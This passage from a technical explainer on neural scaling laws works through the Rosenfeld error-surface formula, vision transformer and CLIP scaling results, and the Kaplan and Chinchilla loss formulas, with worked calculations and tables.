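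The constants do make sense if D is a fraction of the full dataset and N a fraction of the largest network. This reading is an inference, because neither the paper nor the doctoral thesis that extends it mentions fractions. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (Rosenfeld, 2021), the thesis, defines N as the total number of parameters. For ImageNet and the text datasets, the largest network is also the base model, the standard version that the team scaled down. For the small image datasets, the grid also includes networks larger than the base model, which has 0.7 million parameters. If N were a fraction of that base model, the formula would give an error below 10% for a CIFAR-10 network with 2,700 parameters, which is hardly credible. With N as a fraction of the largest network, the formula gives 44%.

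The paper also approximates the floor as ε₀·c/η, which is accurate only when c is much smaller than η. That holds for ImageNet, where the approximation gives 0.196 and the full formula gives 0.192. For PTB the approximation gives 4.86, which is higher than the loss at full size, so the floors in the table come from the full formula.

### A worked example

At full size on ImageNet, N and D are both 1, so

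s = 1 + 0.76 + 3.63 = 5.39

and the error is 0.999 × 5.39 / √(5.39² + 18.5²), or 0.28.

With an eighth of the images, the data term rises from 1 to 8^0.75, or 4.76. With a sixteenth of the parameters, the model term rises from 0.76 to 0.76 × 16^0.61, or 4.12. With both cuts, s is 12.51 and the error is 0.56, twice as high as before. Cutting only the data would give an error of 0.44 and cutting only the network 0.43, so each cut alone raises the error by about the same amount.

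The full-size network has the following learning curve:

| Share of ImageNet | Data term | s | Error | Slope from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 22.63 | 27.02 | 0.82 | – |
| 1/32 | 13.45 | 17.84 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 1/16 | 8.00 | 12.39 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 1/8 | 4.76 | 9.15 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 1/4 | 2.83 | 7.22 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1/2 | 1.68 | 6.07 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.39 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

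The data exponent is 0.75, but the curve is never steeper than about 0.33 on log-log axes. The random-guess level flattens the top of the curve, and the other two terms flatten the bottom. Doubling the data from half of ImageNet to all of it removes 10% of the error, whereas an exponent of 0.75 alone would remove 41%. Hestness and colleagues drew a straight line through their ImageNet results and reported an exponent of 0.309, which is close to the steepest slope of this curve. The two studies used different networks and chose them differently, but their exponents differ much more than their learning curves do.

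### Why the exponents differ so much

Across the nine datasets, the data exponent ranges from 0.40 to 1.10 and the model exponent from 0.22 to 1.16. Some of this variation comes from the fitting, and some presumably reflects real differences between the tasks.

All the data exponents are larger than those Hestness and colleagues found for comparable tasks, as you would expect when a formula separates out a floor. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, mentions a study that fitted error rates with a power law plus a constant and found exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, also larger than those of Hestness and colleagues. The formula from Rosenfeld and colleagues separates out the random-guess plateau and the effect of model size too, so its exponents describe an even smaller part of the error.

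Some of the exponents also rest on very little evidence. The model exponent for DTD, a texture dataset of 5,640 images, is the largest in the table at 1.16, but its coefficient b is tiny. With the full dataset, the data term is 1, and the model term is 0.67 for the smallest network, 0.13 for the next and below 0.03 for the other five. Almost all the information about this exponent therefore comes from two of the seven network sizes. For nearly every network, the amount of data limited the error more than model size did.

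Guessing uniformly among the 10,000 words in PTB's vocabulary would give a loss of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, but the fitted random-guess level for this text dataset is 6.10. This is probably because even a very small network quickly learns which words are common, which alone lowers the loss considerably. If so, the top of the fitted surface for text is the loss of a model that has learned little beyond word frequencies.

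### Floors near zero

Four of the six image datasets have a fitted floor of practically zero. For DTD and Aircraft, this can't be a measurement of the best possible result, since the formula still gives errors of 75% and 66% at full size. When all the measured points lie far above the floor, a small floor and no floor fit them about equally well. The formula does not allow negative values of c, so a fit that would otherwise give a slightly negative floor stops at zero.

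CIFAR-10 is less clear, because its error at full size is only about 5%. Rosenfeld's thesis later used the same dataset to investigate where the error floor comes from. The usual explanation is noise in the labels, and another is that the network cannot represent the correct answer at any finite size. To remove both possible causes, Rosenfeld split CIFAR-10 into two parts, trained a small "teacher" network on one, and had it label the images in the other. "Student" networks, ranging from a quarter of the teacher's width to eight times its width, then learned from those labels. The labels contain no noise, because they follow a fixed rule, and a student at least as wide as the teacher can represent that rule exactly.

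Their landscape had the usual shape, and the 2019 formula fitted it well. Error fell as a power law in D, with no sudden drop to zero, even for students large enough to copy the teacher perfectly. It also levelled off as both the students and the dataset grew. Rosenfeld concluded that this plateau arises because training fails to find the right function, even though the network could represent it. If that is correct, a fitted error floor depends partly on the training method, and a better method could lower it.

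This conclusion is somewhat at odds with the earlier result on CIFAR-10, where the fitted formula had no floor even with the ordinary, noisy labels. A plateau over a few doublings of a small dataset is also weak evidence about what would happen with unlimited data. The experiment is more convincing on the power law itself, which persisted without noisy labels and without any limit on what the larger students could represent.

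### The largest useful network for a fixed dataset

With D fixed, a growing network eventually becomes data-limited. Rosenfeld and colleagues define the largest useful network as the one for which the data term is T times the model term, where T is a threshold such as 10:

D^(−β) = T·b·N^(−α)

Solving for N gives

N_max = (b·T)^(1/α) · D^(β/α)

For all of ImageNet and T = 10, the largest useful network is 7.6^(1/0.61), or about 28, times the size of ResNet-50, giving it roughly 710 million parameters. Its error would be 24.7%, compared with 27.9% for ResNet-50. An infinitely large network would reach 24.3%, so adding parameters beyond 710 million would lower the error by less than half a percentage point. With half the images, the largest useful network shrinks to about 300 million parameters.

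These numbers lie far outside the measured grid, which ends at 25.5 million parameters, and they hold only if the same training recipe still works for a network 28 times as large. They also depend on the ratio of two uncertain exponents, β/α, which is 1.23 here, so the useful size grows faster than the dataset. Hestness and colleagues found that the best ResNet for ImageNet grew only as the 0.57 power of D. The definitions differ, since theirs was the size with the lowest error in a search, while in this formula the error keeps falling as N grows. Still, for ten times the data, the formula implies 17 times the parameters, while the result from Hestness and colleagues implies 3.7 times.

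The same reasoning gives the largest useful dataset for a fixed network, where the model term is T times the data term:

D_max = (T/b)^(1/β) · N^(α/β)

For ResNet-50 and T = 10, that is about 31 times the size of ImageNet, or some 37 million images. The formula printed in the paper has T on the wrong side of the fraction. With T = 10, it would give about 80,000 images, where the error is still 54% and falling quickly.

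Rosenfeld and colleagues also used the formula to state a condition for reaching a given error with the least computation, three years before Hoffmann and colleagues published one for large language models.

### How well the formula fits

The team judged the fit by the relative divergence, which is the error the formula predicts minus the measured error, divided by the measured error. For ten-fold cross-validation, they divided the grid points into ten groups, fitted the constants to nine, compared the formula's predictions with the tenth, and repeated this for every group. Even for the worst dataset, the mean divergence was below 1% and the standard deviation below 5%.

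The standard deviation is more informative than the mean, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the mean. At an error of 0.28, a 5% divergence is 1.4 percentage points. Part of this is unavoidable, since training runs with different random seeds give slightly different errors. In later experiments on CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld measured a standard deviation of 3.4% between repeated runs. A formula with five or six constants that comes within 5% on 42 to 49 points is thus not far from the limit set by this random variation. But most of the held-out points had fitted points on either side, so this part of the study mainly tested how well the formula interpolates.

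Rosenfeld and colleagues then checked whether the formula depends on the details of their setup. On CIFAR-10 they made networks deeper instead of wider, by adding layers within each block, and the formula fitted about as well. It also agreed with published results for EfficientNet, a family of image networks that grow in width, depth and image resolution together, though those results vary only model size. On CIFAR-100 they trained two further designs, VGG and DenseNet, each with both SGD and Adam. The mean divergence stayed below 1% and the standard deviation below 6%. These checks support the form of the equation across designs and optimizers, but not the use of the same constants for different designs.

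Rosenfeld concluded from the depth experiments that error depends on width and depth separately rather than on the parameter count itself, which is why the formula needs a scaling policy.

Pruning makes this clearer, because it reduces the number of weights without changing the width or depth. In the thesis, Rosenfeld repeatedly removed the 20% of weights closest to zero and retrained the network each time. The error stayed flat at first, then rose as a power law, and finally levelled off at a high plateau. The 2019 formula did not fit this curve well because the error left its low plateau in a different way, although the overall pattern seems similar to how error changes as model size decreases. A new formula fitted 4,301 pruned CIFAR-10 networks with a mean divergence below 2% and a standard deviation below 6%. It implies that two networks with the same number of weights can have different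 errors if one was built small and the other was pruned to that size.

### Predicting the large runs from a small corner

The harder test was extrapolation. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula only to points with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, then compared it with all the points above both limits. For ImageNet, they used 20 small runs for the fit and six large ones for the test.

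| Dataset | Mean divergence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| WikiText-103 | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The ImageNet result is impressive given how far the formula was extrapolated. According to the constants from the full grid, the best of the small runs had an error of about 0.56, while the six test points lay between 0.41 and 0.28. A divergence of 4.5% at the largest size is about 1.3 percentage points. However, the mean divergence is no longer close to zero, as it was when the fit covered the whole grid. It is positive, so the formula's error predictions were slightly too high on average.

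The text result looks several times better partly because the loss falls less. From the corner of the small grid to full size, the fitted loss on WikiText-103 drops by about 21%, while the fitted ImageNet error drops by half. Relative to these drops, the standard deviations are similar, at roughly a twelfth for text and a tenth for images, but the bias is still smaller on text.

MIT CSAIL's *Predicting how well neural networks will scale*, the university's announcement of the work, reports a fiftyfold saving in compute. As a rough check, if the compute for a run is proportional to N times D, the grid's 20 small ImageNet runs together used about 1/51 as much as the single full-size run. This excludes the compute needed to find good training settings, which the team took from existing work on each network.

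Caballero and colleagues later tested how well six formulas extrapolate on image and language tasks. Neither the plain additive formula nor an extension of it for repeated data came first on any task. Neither version had a cap at the random-guess level, so the comparison does not show how well the complete 2019 formula would have done.

### Where it fails

Extrapolation failed when the small runs were too close to the random-guess level. This happened on Aircraft, DTD and UCF101, the smallest image datasets. On Aircraft, an eighth of the data is at most 1,250 images, or about a dozen per category. With the constants from the full grid, the formula predicts that a network a sixteenth of the largest size would have an error of 98.4% on this much data, against 99% for guessing. All the smaller runs would fall between these two values, where random variation can easily hide the differences, so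 they contain almost no information about how fast the error falls once it starts to.

Comparing network designs on small runs has the same problem. If two designs both still perform close to chance, their ranking is weak evidence of which one will be better at full size.

Points just past the plateau can also distort the fit. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) describes a transitional stage in which error falls quickly but does not yet follow a power law. A power law plus a constant gave accurate estimates only when the fit excluded all points before the power-law stage. The envelope function is meant to account for this transition, but it has a fixed shape, and Rosenfeld and colleagues list their treatment of the transition as a limitation.

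The formula also assumes that a tiny network with plenty of data and a large network with almost no data plateau at the same error. This is reasonable for balanced image datasets, where both networks can only guess among equally common categories. It is doubtful for text, because a tiny network can still learn word frequencies from a large dataset, while a large network with hardly any text cannot. This is why the fitted surface for WikiText-103 deviates visibly from the measured one.

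A fit can also have too few points. The team recommends at least two sizes along each axis and at least as many points in total as there are constants. A two-by-two grid has only four points, while the formula for images has five constants, so the grid can be fitted exactly by many different surfaces. Running more closely spaced sizes at the small end adds points with little extra compute.

On UCF101, the test error rose slightly again for the largest networks. The training error did not, so the cause was overfitting, meaning that the networks fit the training images too closely and did worse on the test images. The formula cannot reproduce this rise because its fifth criterion rules out any increase in error as N grows. Rosenfeld and colleagues expected the error to rise eventually on every dataset, at a point that varies between datasets, but the grids for the other eight showed at most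 a plateau.

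## How the surface flattens for large image classifiers

The 2019 surface for ImageNet ended at 25.5 million parameters and 1.2 million photographs. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) went far beyond both limits, training image classifiers with 5 million to almost 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion images. They used vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process the patches as a language model processes tokens. In a name such as L/16, L means that the network is "large" and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels.

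### Two bottlenecks in one grid

Most of the runs used JFT-3B, a private Google collection of nearly 3 billion images. Its labels cover about 30,000 categories, come from a semi-automatic process and contain mistakes. Zhai and colleagues trained networks on 30 million, 300 million, 1 billion or 3 billion images and measured how well each transferred to ImageNet. For the ten-shot test, they froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs, using ten labelled images per category. For the fine-tuning test, they continued training the whole network on all of ImageNet. D therefore counts the images used in the first stage of training (pre-training), while the error is measured on ImageNet.

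The team trained each combination for several lengths of time. This table gives the lowest ten-shot error, in percent, among those runs.

| Network | Parameters | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti/16 | 5.5 million | 48.4 | 48.1 | 47.8 | 47.9 |
| S/16 | 22 million | 33.5 | 32.5 | 32.6 | 32.4 |
| B/16 | 86 million | 28.6 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 23.2 |
| L/16 | 303 million | 27.8 | 20.5 | 19.0 | 18.5 |

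L/16 levels off at 27% to 28% error with 30 million images but reaches 19% with a billion. On the smaller dataset, its error was lowest after 400,000 training steps and had risen to 32.8% after 4 million. The smallest network, Ti/16, barely improves with a hundred times as many images, and its curves for the four datasets coincide.

So Ti/16 is limited by its capacity throughout the table. L/16 is limited by data in the first column, where it does hardly better than B/16 despite having 3.5 times as many parameters. With 3 billion images, moving from B/16 to L/16 reduces the error by a fifth.

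The additive formula does not describe this pattern well, because it implies that extra data lowers every network's error by the same number of percentage points. In the table, going from 30 million to 3 billion images lowers the error by 0.5 points for Ti/16, 1.1 for S/16, 5.4 for B/16 and 9.3 for L/16. The random-guess cap in the 2019 formula would shrink the benefit for Ti/16 by only about a quarter relative to L/16. Rosenfeld and colleagues devised that formula for networks tested on the same kind of data they had trained on, so transfer may account for part of the mismatch.

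Fine-tuning makes the surface flatter. Over the same change in data, L/16's error falls only from 14.4% to 11.5%, presumably because the ImageNet photographs make up for some of what the smaller dataset lacked.

Error depends on more than the number of parameters and training images. S/16 and S/32 both have 22 million parameters, but S/32 divides each image into a quarter as many patches, needs a quarter of the computation, and ends at 41% error, compared with 32% for S/16. When Zhai and colleagues replaced an older collection of 300 million images with JFT-3B, accuracy improved by about 1%. The improvement appeared even before training had completed one pass through the older collection, so the two collections must differ in more than size.

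### The double-saturating power law

Zhai and colleagues summarised their results with a formula for error against compute:

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

C is the pre-training compute, measured in days on one core of Google's TPUv3 chip. The exponent b sets the slope of the straight middle stretch, and a sets its height. The constant c is the error that remains with unlimited compute.

The constant d treats every network as if it had already done d core-days of training. This hardly matters when C is much larger than d. As C shrinks to zero, the error approaches a·d^(−b) + c instead of growing without limit. The team added d because even a trivial classifier, such as one that always names the most common category, is sometimes right. They called the curve a double-saturating power law because it flattens at both ends. Its straight section covered more than a hundredfold range of compute.

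The formula does not include N or D. The curve runs through the best result at each level of compute, whichever network, dataset and training length produced it, so it is an envelope of the surface. Ti/16 follows the envelope at first, then leaves it and levels off near 48%.

The exponent b therefore differs from both α and β. In the additive example with both exponents at 0.25, if compute is proportional to N·D, the best allocation is to increase N and D each as the square root of C. The error above the floor then falls as C^(−0.125), which is half the exponent for N or D alone.

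Zhai and colleagues suggest that the floor in the error rate, c, reflects a performance ceiling of ImageNet itself. They point out that, unlike a floor in the loss, it cannot be interpreted as the entropy of the data. Their largest network, G/14, reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet's original labels, compared with 88.55% for the best earlier vision transformer. On ReaL, a corrected set of labels for the same test photographs, the gain was much smaller, from 90.72% to 90.81%.

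The formula also fitted training runs on 1 million to 13 million images from ImageNet-21k, a public dataset. It fitted less well when models were tested on recognising pet breeds, and the team acknowledged that the law might not be universal.

### Why error rates bend more than losses

An error rate cannot exceed 1, but cross-entropy has no upper limit, because a network can give the right answer a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Caballero and colleagues include a cap for measures such as the error rate and set it to infinity for cross-entropy. Loss curves can still start with a plateau, because random guessing gives a finite loss, but they tend to leave it sooner than error curves do.

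The error rate changes only when photographs cross the threshold between a wrong answer and a right one, and early in learning few are near it. Suppose a network looking at a photograph gives the most likely wrong category a probability of 0.05. If training raises the probability of the right category from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss on that photograph falls from 6.9 to 4.6, but the answer is still wrong. At 0.06 the right category overtakes the wrong one, and the answer becomes correct. A further rise to 0.99 reduces the loss from 2.8 to 0.01 but leaves the error rate unchanged.

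Zhai and colleagues note that an earlier study of generative models measured the loss and saw no flattening at the low-compute end. Its smallest models may already have been too large to show it, or the loss may flatten only when performance is much worse. A loss curve can also look straight because a constant floor makes up most of the loss. This is probably why the shallow lines for language models from 2017 looked straight.

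No fixed rule converts an exponent for the loss into one for top-1 error, because the relation between loss and error rate changes along the curve. If the error rate were always the same power of the loss, the two exponents would differ by a constant factor. The relation also depends on how overconfident a network is, since overconfidence raises the loss on wrong answers without changing how many there are.

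*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* reports that on CIFAR-100, the smallest network in one family had an average confidence of 0.43 and an accuracy of 42%, so the two nearly matched. A network with 1.2 million parameters had an average confidence of 0.83 but an accuracy of only 72%.

*Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports fits to both the error rate and the loss of the same networks. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, the exponent for model size was 4.9 for the error rate and 0.85 for the loss. The exponents for pre-training data were much closer, at 0.62 for the error rate and 0.60 for the loss.

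### An estimator with both limits built in

The double-saturating formula handles the upper limit indirectly, by shifting the horizontal axis. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, put the random-guess level E₀ and the floor E∞ into the formula explicitly:

(E − E∞) / (E₀ − E)^s = a·x^(−k)

Here x is the number of images the network has seen in training, counting repeats. Near the random-guess level, E₀ − E is close to zero, so the left side is very large and x is tiny. Far below that level, E₀ − E hardly changes, and the formula turns into an ordinary power law with a floor. The constant s controls how strongly the upper limit bends the curve. At s = 0 the upper limit disappears, leaving exactly a power law plus a constant.

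The team tested the formula on 72 image tasks. They pre-trained six networks on JFT-300M: two sizes each of ResNet, vision transformer and MLP-Mixer (which mixes information between patches with fully connected layers). They then measured each network's error on four datasets, with 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per category. For each task, they fitted the curve to the first half of the range of x and used it to predict the second half.

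In more than 70% of the tasks, the new estimator predicted better than a plain power law, a power law with a floor, and the formula Bansal and colleagues used for translation. This is good evidence for including both limits, although the predictions extended only one doubling ahead.

Results on text support part of the contrast between error and loss. For five language models, a power law with a floor predicted the loss about as well as the new estimator, which also includes an upper limit. A plain power law had prediction errors 8 to about 50 times as large as the new estimator's. Those loss curves had apparently left the upper plateau but still needed a floor. For five translation models, however, the new estimator predicted the loss better than the power law with a floor every time (once only narrowly), so a loss curve can also show the upper bend.

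Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also showed that a wide range of exponents can fit the same curve almost equally well. They fitted a power law with a floor to one vision transformer's ten-shot ImageNet error at up to 500 million images seen. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 gave nearly identical curves over that range. An exponent of 0.24 fit best, but 0.40 gave the best predictions beyond a billion images.

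### Open language-vision models

The most extensive recent measurements come from networks trained on images and their captions. For *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues trained two designs, CLIP and MaMMUT, on public data in 2025. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and MaMMUT also learns to write captions. The networks are not trained on ImageNet itself, and they classify an ImageNet photograph by picking the category name that matches it best.

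The study covers 15 network configurations and 11 amounts of training, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion image-caption pairs. The main dataset holds 1.4 billion pairs, so the longest runs go through it about twice.

The team fitted the double-saturating power law to the best result at each level of compute, so this curve is also an envelope. For CLIP, they give a = 57.9, b = 0.227, c = 0.111 and d = 18.4, with compute in billions of operations. The value given for d is almost certainly the natural logarithm of the shift, because the error rate at zero compute is then 100%, as it should be. If 18.4 were the shift itself, that error rate would be 3,000%. Using the logarithm, the fitted curve for CLIP is as follows.

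| Compute (operations) | Error | Slope from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 0.98 | – |
| 10^17 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| 10^18 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 10^19 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 10^20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10^21 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The two bends nearly meet, so the curve never gets as steep as its exponent, as with the 2019 learning curve for ImageNet.

Leaving out the floor made predictions worse. The team fitted curves with and without a floor to runs below 2.5 × 10^20 operations, then used them to predict the error of three larger runs for each design. For the largest MaMMUT network, the predicted error was 17.5% without a floor and 20.3% with one, and the measured error was 20.6%. For the largest CLIP network, the predicted error was 19.4% without a floor and 22.7% with one, and the measured error was 21.6%.

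The value of the floor is much less certain than the need for one. MaMMUT's fitted floor was 7.6% when the learning rate declined during training and 19.8% when it stayed constant. A MaMMUT network trained for longer reached an error of 19.7%, slightly below the constant-rate floor. This fits Rosenfeld's conclusion that a floor depends partly on the training method.

The exponents are also a poor guide to which design improves faster. They are nearly equal, at 0.227 for CLIP and 0.233 for MaMMUT, but CLIP has the lower error at small scale and MaMMUT overtakes it somewhere between 10^19 and 10^20 operations.

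### Very small networks on CIFAR-100

At the other end of the size range, Alnemari and colleagues measured a slice of the error surface in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (March 2026) by training every network on the same 50,000 CIFAR-100 images. They trained eight sizes of ScaleCNN, a plain convolutional family, from 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters, and ten sizes of MobileNetV2, from 214,000 to 19.8 million. They trained each size five times with different random seeds.

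Straight-line fits on log-log axes gave exponents of 0.156 for ScaleCNN and 0.106 for MobileNetV2. The exponents varied between seeds by only 0.002 and 0.001, respectively, which shows that the runs are repeatable but not that a straight line is the right fit. For ScaleCNN, the measured error is about 9% above the line for the smallest network, 6% below it for mid-sized networks, and 6% above it for the largest, a regular curve that random variation would not produce.

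A power law that levels off at 20% error is enough to explain the bend. With an exponent of 0.39, it comes within about 0.3 percentage points of all eight ScaleCNN averages, which is roughly the variation between seeds. If the curve keeps its shape, 20% is the error at which this family would level off when trained on 50,000 images. Lower error is possible on the task, since G/14 had a ten-shot error of 12.5% on CIFAR-100 after pre-training on 3 billion images.

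Alnemari and colleagues warn that 8 to 10 model sizes are too few to distinguish a power law from other smooth curves, such as one that bends gradually from one slope to another. The good fit with a plateau doesn't settle the question either, because a formula with three constants has a lot of freedom to fit eight points. They recommend testing more closely spaced sizes and formally comparing the formulas.

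MobileNetV2 also shows that local slopes can mislead. Its slope was 0.44 between the two smallest sizes, then 0.08, then 0.23. The pattern was the same for all five seeds, so it was not noise. The team guesses that at certain widths a narrow layer crosses a whole-number threshold, which abruptly changes what the network can represent.

Part of the flattening may come from averaging over easy and hard categories. Between the smallest and largest ScaleCNN, error fell by a factor of 3.6 on the five easiest categories (from 22% to 6%) but by a factor of 1.9 on the five hardest (from 90% to 47%). As a network grows, more of its remaining error comes from the hard categories, where error falls more slowly.

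### Few grids vary both quantities

Image studies that vary both the number of parameters and the number of distinct images are still rare in 2025 and 2026, and most of them report only the lowest error at each level of compute. *Model Steering* (2025), for example, reports CLIP training with three network sizes and between 144 million and 624 million image-caption pairs. It fits a plain power law to those lowest errors, with no error floor and no separate terms for model size and dataset size.

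Yang and colleagues fitted a surface with three additive terms, for model size, pre-training images and fine-tuning images. They used four vision transformers, from 2.5 million to 38 million parameters, and seven fractions of each dataset, from 5% to 100%. Some of the fitted exponents are implausible. On CIFAR-10, fitting the loss gave an exponent of about 25 for model size, so doubling the network would divide the model-size term by about 45 million. They attribute the unusual CIFAR-10 values to the dataset's small images and few categories. A more likely reason is that, with only four model sizes, the fit assigns nearly the whole effect of size to the step up from the smallest network.

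Outside classification, *Compute-Optimal Network Design for Echocardiography Myocardial Segmentation and Perfusion Quantification* (2026) fits the loss as a function of N and D for networks that outline the heart muscle in ultrasound images, and each new dataset needs its own fit.

One reason for the shortage is the amount of compute required. The language-vision study used about 2.3 million GPU hours, and its longest runs still had to repeat images because the dataset was too small. The 2021 tables from Zhai and colleagues therefore remain unusually valuable for large classifiers, because they give the error for each combination of network, dataset and training length, not only the best result for a given amount of compute.

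## Two formulas for the loss of language models

Researchers have measured error surfaces much more densely for language models than for image classifiers. Two formulas, one from OpenAI in 2020 and one from DeepMind in 2022, have shaped how they summarise the results. Both give the loss as a function of model size N and amount of training data D, but they combine N and D differently, and only the DeepMind formula includes a floor, a positive loss that remains however large N and D become.

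### The 2020 formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. They left embeddings out of the parameter count N because, without them, models of different depths followed a single trend. At a fixed N, the shape of the network changed the loss by only a few percent.

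To measure N and D together, they also trained on subsets of the text, the smallest with about 22 million tokens. A model could go through its subset many times, and training stopped when the test loss stopped falling. They fitted the results with this formula (the paper writes αN for α and αD for β):

L = [(Nc/N)^(α/β) + Dc/D]^β

The team built the formula to meet three requirements. The first is that it must allow for a change of tokenizer, which multiplies the loss by some overall factor because longer tokens are harder to predict. Adjusting Nc and Dc accounts for that factor, so these two constants have no fundamental meaning.

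The formula must also reduce to an ordinary power law when only model size or only data is limited. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and the loss is (Nc/N)^α. With unlimited model size, the loss is (Dc/D)^β.

The last requirement is that the loss of a fixed model approaches its plateau in whole powers of 1/D. Kaplan and colleagues called this requirement more speculative than the others. They based it on an argument about random fluctuations in the training sample, which Bahri and colleagues later used for their variance-limited case. Because of this requirement, N and D enter the formula differently, with a power of 1 on Dc/D inside the brackets and a power of α/β on Nc/N. A symmetric version, [(Nc/N)^α + (Dc/D)^β]^k, would have needed a fifth constant and would not have met the requirement. Videau and colleagues returned to the symmetric version in 2026 and added a floor.

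When N is fixed, the 2020 formula becomes L = a·(1/D + C)^p, the learning curve that Bansal and colleagues later fitted to translation.

| Fit | α (model) | β (data) | Nc | Dc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both axes together | 0.076 | 0.103 | 6.4 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| Each axis separately | 0.076 | 0.095 | 8.8 × 10^13 | 5.4 × 10^13 |

The two values of Dc differ by a factor of three, but this has little effect on the loss when the exponent is near 0.1. For an unlimited model and a billion tokens, the joint fit gives a loss of 2.74 and the separate fit gives 2.82. The separate data fit came from a single network of about 708 million parameters, whose limited size may have flattened the curve a little and so lowered the exponent.

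For a model with 100 million parameters trained on a billion tokens, the model term in the brackets is about 19,200 and the data term is 18,000. Their sum, raised to the power 0.103, gives a loss of 2.96. The loss would fall to 2.76 with unlimited data, or to 2.74 with unlimited parameters.

The formula fitted well except on the smallest subset, where one pass through the text took only 40 training steps.

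### How much text a model needs

Kaplan and colleagues used the formula to work out when a shortage of text starts to raise the loss. They divided the loss at a given D by the loss the same model would reach with unlimited data. In the formula, this ratio depends only on N^0.74/D, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to keep the ratio the same.

Runs with different random seeds differed in loss by about 0.02. To keep the penalty within that margin, a model needs roughly

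D ≥ 5,000·N^0.74

This comes to about 4 billion tokens for a model with 100 million parameters and about 23 billion, all of WebText2, for one with a billion. The rule applies to models trained until they stop improving, which the team noted is usually not the best use of compute.

For compute, they used a different formula, in which N and the number of training steps S contribute separately:

L = (Nc/N)^0.077 + (Sc/S)^0.76

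Their advice to build much larger models came from this formula and from direct measurements, not from the joint surface over N and D. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many tokens, and stop training at a loss about 10% above what the model could eventually reach.

### A surface that falls to zero

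In the 2020 formula, loss approaches zero as N and D grow without limit, which would require text to be perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trends must eventually level off, but saw no sign of this in their measurements.

They did find a contradiction at larger scales. Their compute-efficient training adds data so slowly that its predicted loss would eventually fall below the limit set by the amount of data. The two predictions cross at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. The team conjectured that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the entropy of text. Two years later, DeepMind's fit gave a minimum loss of 1.69. The agreement is probably luck, because the crossing point was very uncertain and the two teams used different texts and tokenizers.

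### The additive formula of 2022

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. No run went through the text collection more than once, so D in the 2022 formula measures both the amount of distinct text and the length of training, whereas in the 2020 experiments a model with little text could keep training on it.

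They wanted to find the best N and D for a given amount of compute, and estimated this in three ways:

1. They trained each model size for four different lengths of time, then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.
2. They chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against model size, the loss forms a valley, and a fitted parabola locates its lowest point.
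3. They fitted a formula to the final losses from both sets of runs and calculated the best N and D from it.

Only the third method describes the whole surface. Its formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, uses the same additive form as the 2019 formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues but omits that formula's cap at the random-guess level.

Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at the three terms by splitting the loss into gaps. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The model term is the further loss of the best possible transformer with N parameters. The data term is the gap between that transformer and the one that training actually produces from a single pass over D tokens. In principle this last gap could depend on N as well. The team assumed that it depends only on D, citing theory about how fast gradient-based training converges, and this assumption makes the formula additive. The same kind of theory suggested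 exponents of about 0.5 for both terms, but the fitted ones were lower:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

These are the constants printed in the paper. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that rounding and a fitting procedure that stopped too early had distorted them, and published new estimates.

### A model with 70 billion parameters

The team tested its conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For the model term, 70 billion raised to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by this is 0.083. For the data term, 1.4 trillion raised to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7 divided by this is 0.163. The predicted loss is

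1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

The floor makes up 87% of this loss, and limited data accounts for about two thirds of the rest. Doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.029, and doubling the model's size would lower it by 0.018. Either change would double the compute, so at this point it is better to use extra compute on more data than on a larger model.

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using a similar amount of compute to Chinchilla. For Gopher, the model term is 0.052 and the data term is 0.251, so the predicted loss is 1.99. As the formula predicts, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, and this was true on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of texts. Chinchilla also scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

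### How the two surfaces differ

| Case | 2020 formula | Additive formula |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited data | (Nc/N)^α | E + A/N^α |
| Unlimited model | (Dc/D)^β | E + B/D^β |
| Both unlimited | 0 | E |
| Penalty for limited data, when data is plentiful | Falls as 1/D; larger for larger models | Falls as 1/D^β; the same for all models |

The two formulas' predictions differ most clearly when a small model is given more data. The next table compares them for an increase from 5 billion to 20 billion tokens, which lies within the range of both studies.

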